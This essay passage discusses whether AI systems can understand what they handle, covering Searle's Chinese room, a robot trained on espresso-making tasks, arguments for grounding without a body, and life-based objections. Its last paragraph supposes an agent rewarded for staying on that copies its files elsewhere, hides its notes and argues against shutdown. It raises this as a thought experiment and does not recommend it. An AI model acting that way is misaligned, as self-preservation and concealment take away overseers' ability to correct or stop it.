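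They are more hopeful about robots controlled by a single model that takes in images and instructions and produces movements, and whose training depends on how those movements turn out. Their Brains Blog post mentions the π models of Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. In November 2025 the company described a version that learns from its own attempts. It was first trained on images and text, and then learned to copy people operating the robot's arms by remote control.

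The robot next tried the tasks by itself. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over to correct it. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained before the task was done. Suppose it predicts 400 remaining steps when the robot starts to fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine. If the robot spends 50 steps on this and the prediction falls by 80, to 320, the robot has made more progress than expected, so the training marks the movement as good. If the holder slips and the prediction rises to 600, the training marks the movement as bad. The model then learns to produce movements like those marked good.

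The company reported that the robot could make espresso drinks on a professional machine, fold laundry in people's homes and assemble boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, this further training more than doubled the number the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

The robot has contact, feedback and a task, and the feedback comes from the things its states are supposed to be about. If an internal state correlates with the coffee holder being crooked, training keeps it because crooked holders fall out. People still decide what counts as a success, but whether the holder stays in depends on how the robot inserts it. Training on text rewards a model's state for the Golden Gate Bridge for helping to match what somebody wrote, even if the text is wrong. The robot is therefore a much better candidate for having states about coffee holders than a text-only model is for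 having states about bridges.

This shows that the robot can handle a coffee holder, but not that the model knows what coffee is for, or that its word "coffee" is connected to what it has learned to do with its arms. An engineer would have to check whether the state that guides the arm also affects the words the model produces. If it doesn't, the robot's ability to talk about coffee is separate from its ability to make it, like the two subsystems in Searle's man.

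### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence does not require a body like the robot's. They define grounding as a consistent, causal connection between symbols and things outside the symbols, and they argue that software can have this without being in any particular place. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They cite language models as evidence that prediction needs no grounding. The other three, they argue, need an environment that responds to what the agent does, which could be the internet.

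One example is an agent that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It looks for work it could sell, such as correcting programs, writes small pieces of software and keeps track of what pays best. A person helps by handling bank transfers and proving to websites that a human is present, but contributes no ideas.

The argument is convincing for some words. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has dealt directly with what "file" and "delete" refer to, and a robot's hands would bring it no closer. But an agent could sell hamburgers online for a year and know them only through orders, photographs and complaints. Whether an agent is isolated from the world therefore depends on what it is talking about. Ma and Narayanan admit that physical intuition may require a body, but they don't think intelligence requires physical intuition.

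They also discuss the Chinese room, describing it as a program that translates into Chinese with a dictionary and knows nothing about the language. They say that interactivity solves the problem, because an agent that changes the world and perceives the results can understand causes. This is the robot reply with a web browser in place of the robot, and Searle would answer it as he answered the Yale researchers. Their definition of intelligence doesn't help them, because they allow that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent, so Searle could agree that such an agent was intelligent in their sense and still deny that it understood language.

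### The operator at the espresso machine

Searle's answer extends easily to all these systems. The operator can do the coffee robot's arithmetic by hand, and after a failed attempt he can even do the training, slightly lowering some weights and raising others, without learning that the numbers have anything to do with coffee.

This argument still works against anyone who thinks that the right software would understand whatever it was connected to, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that. They imagine an untrained model whose weights happen, by chance, to be exactly those of a trained one. The two would run the same program and give the same answers, but they hold that only the trained model's states would refer to anything. The untrained model would be like Davidson's Swampman, and would start to acquire reference only if someone trained it further. Whether or not this is plausible,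 it implies that the program isn't enough even for reference, and Searle agrees. The operator doesn't threaten their view, because he runs the model's program but wasn't himself shaped by its training.

Searle would have to argue that a history of training can't produce understanding either. The operator's ignorance doesn't establish this, for the same reason it didn't settle the robot case in 1980. It is even less clear what the operator stands in for in an agent, because the system may include a model, a harness, stored notes and several other programs. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which of these would have the content and leave the question open. Those who think an agent understands should be able to say what in the system does the understanding, and so far they haven't.

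The argument from living needs is in some ways a greater problem for these systems, because its proponents accept that contact and feedback are real but consider them insufficient. Nothing happens to the coffee robot if it spills every cup. Engineers may change its weights, but they do that after good attempts as well as bad ones. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal, and that a complex enough goal in a complex enough digital environment would demand as much intelligence. They may be right about intelligence, but Jonas and his followers were concerned with what failure does to an organism, not with how hard survival is. An organism that fails to survive no longer exists, whereas an agent that fails to earn its money is exactly as it was before.

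Froese and Ziemke's argument has less force against the claim that a robot's internal states are about coffee holders. Training can give a state a function, which it can then fail to perform, whether or not failure is bad for the robot. The conclusion that the robot understands nothing depends on their further premise that only a creature with something at stake can make sense of its surroundings. The robot gives some reason to doubt that premise, since it can tell a crooked holder from a straight one and responds to the difference. Froese and Ziemke would answer that the difference matters only to the people who want coffee.

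An engineer could try to give an agent a stake in its own survival by rewarding it for staying switched on. It might then copy its files to another computer, hide its notes or argue with anyone who tried to stop it, and many people would be inclined to believe that it wanted to continue. But the engineer could have rewarded it for switching itself off as soon as possible, and it would have learned that just as readily. Switching it off also wouldn't be like starving a mouse to death if someone had saved its weights and notes, because the agent could be restarted.
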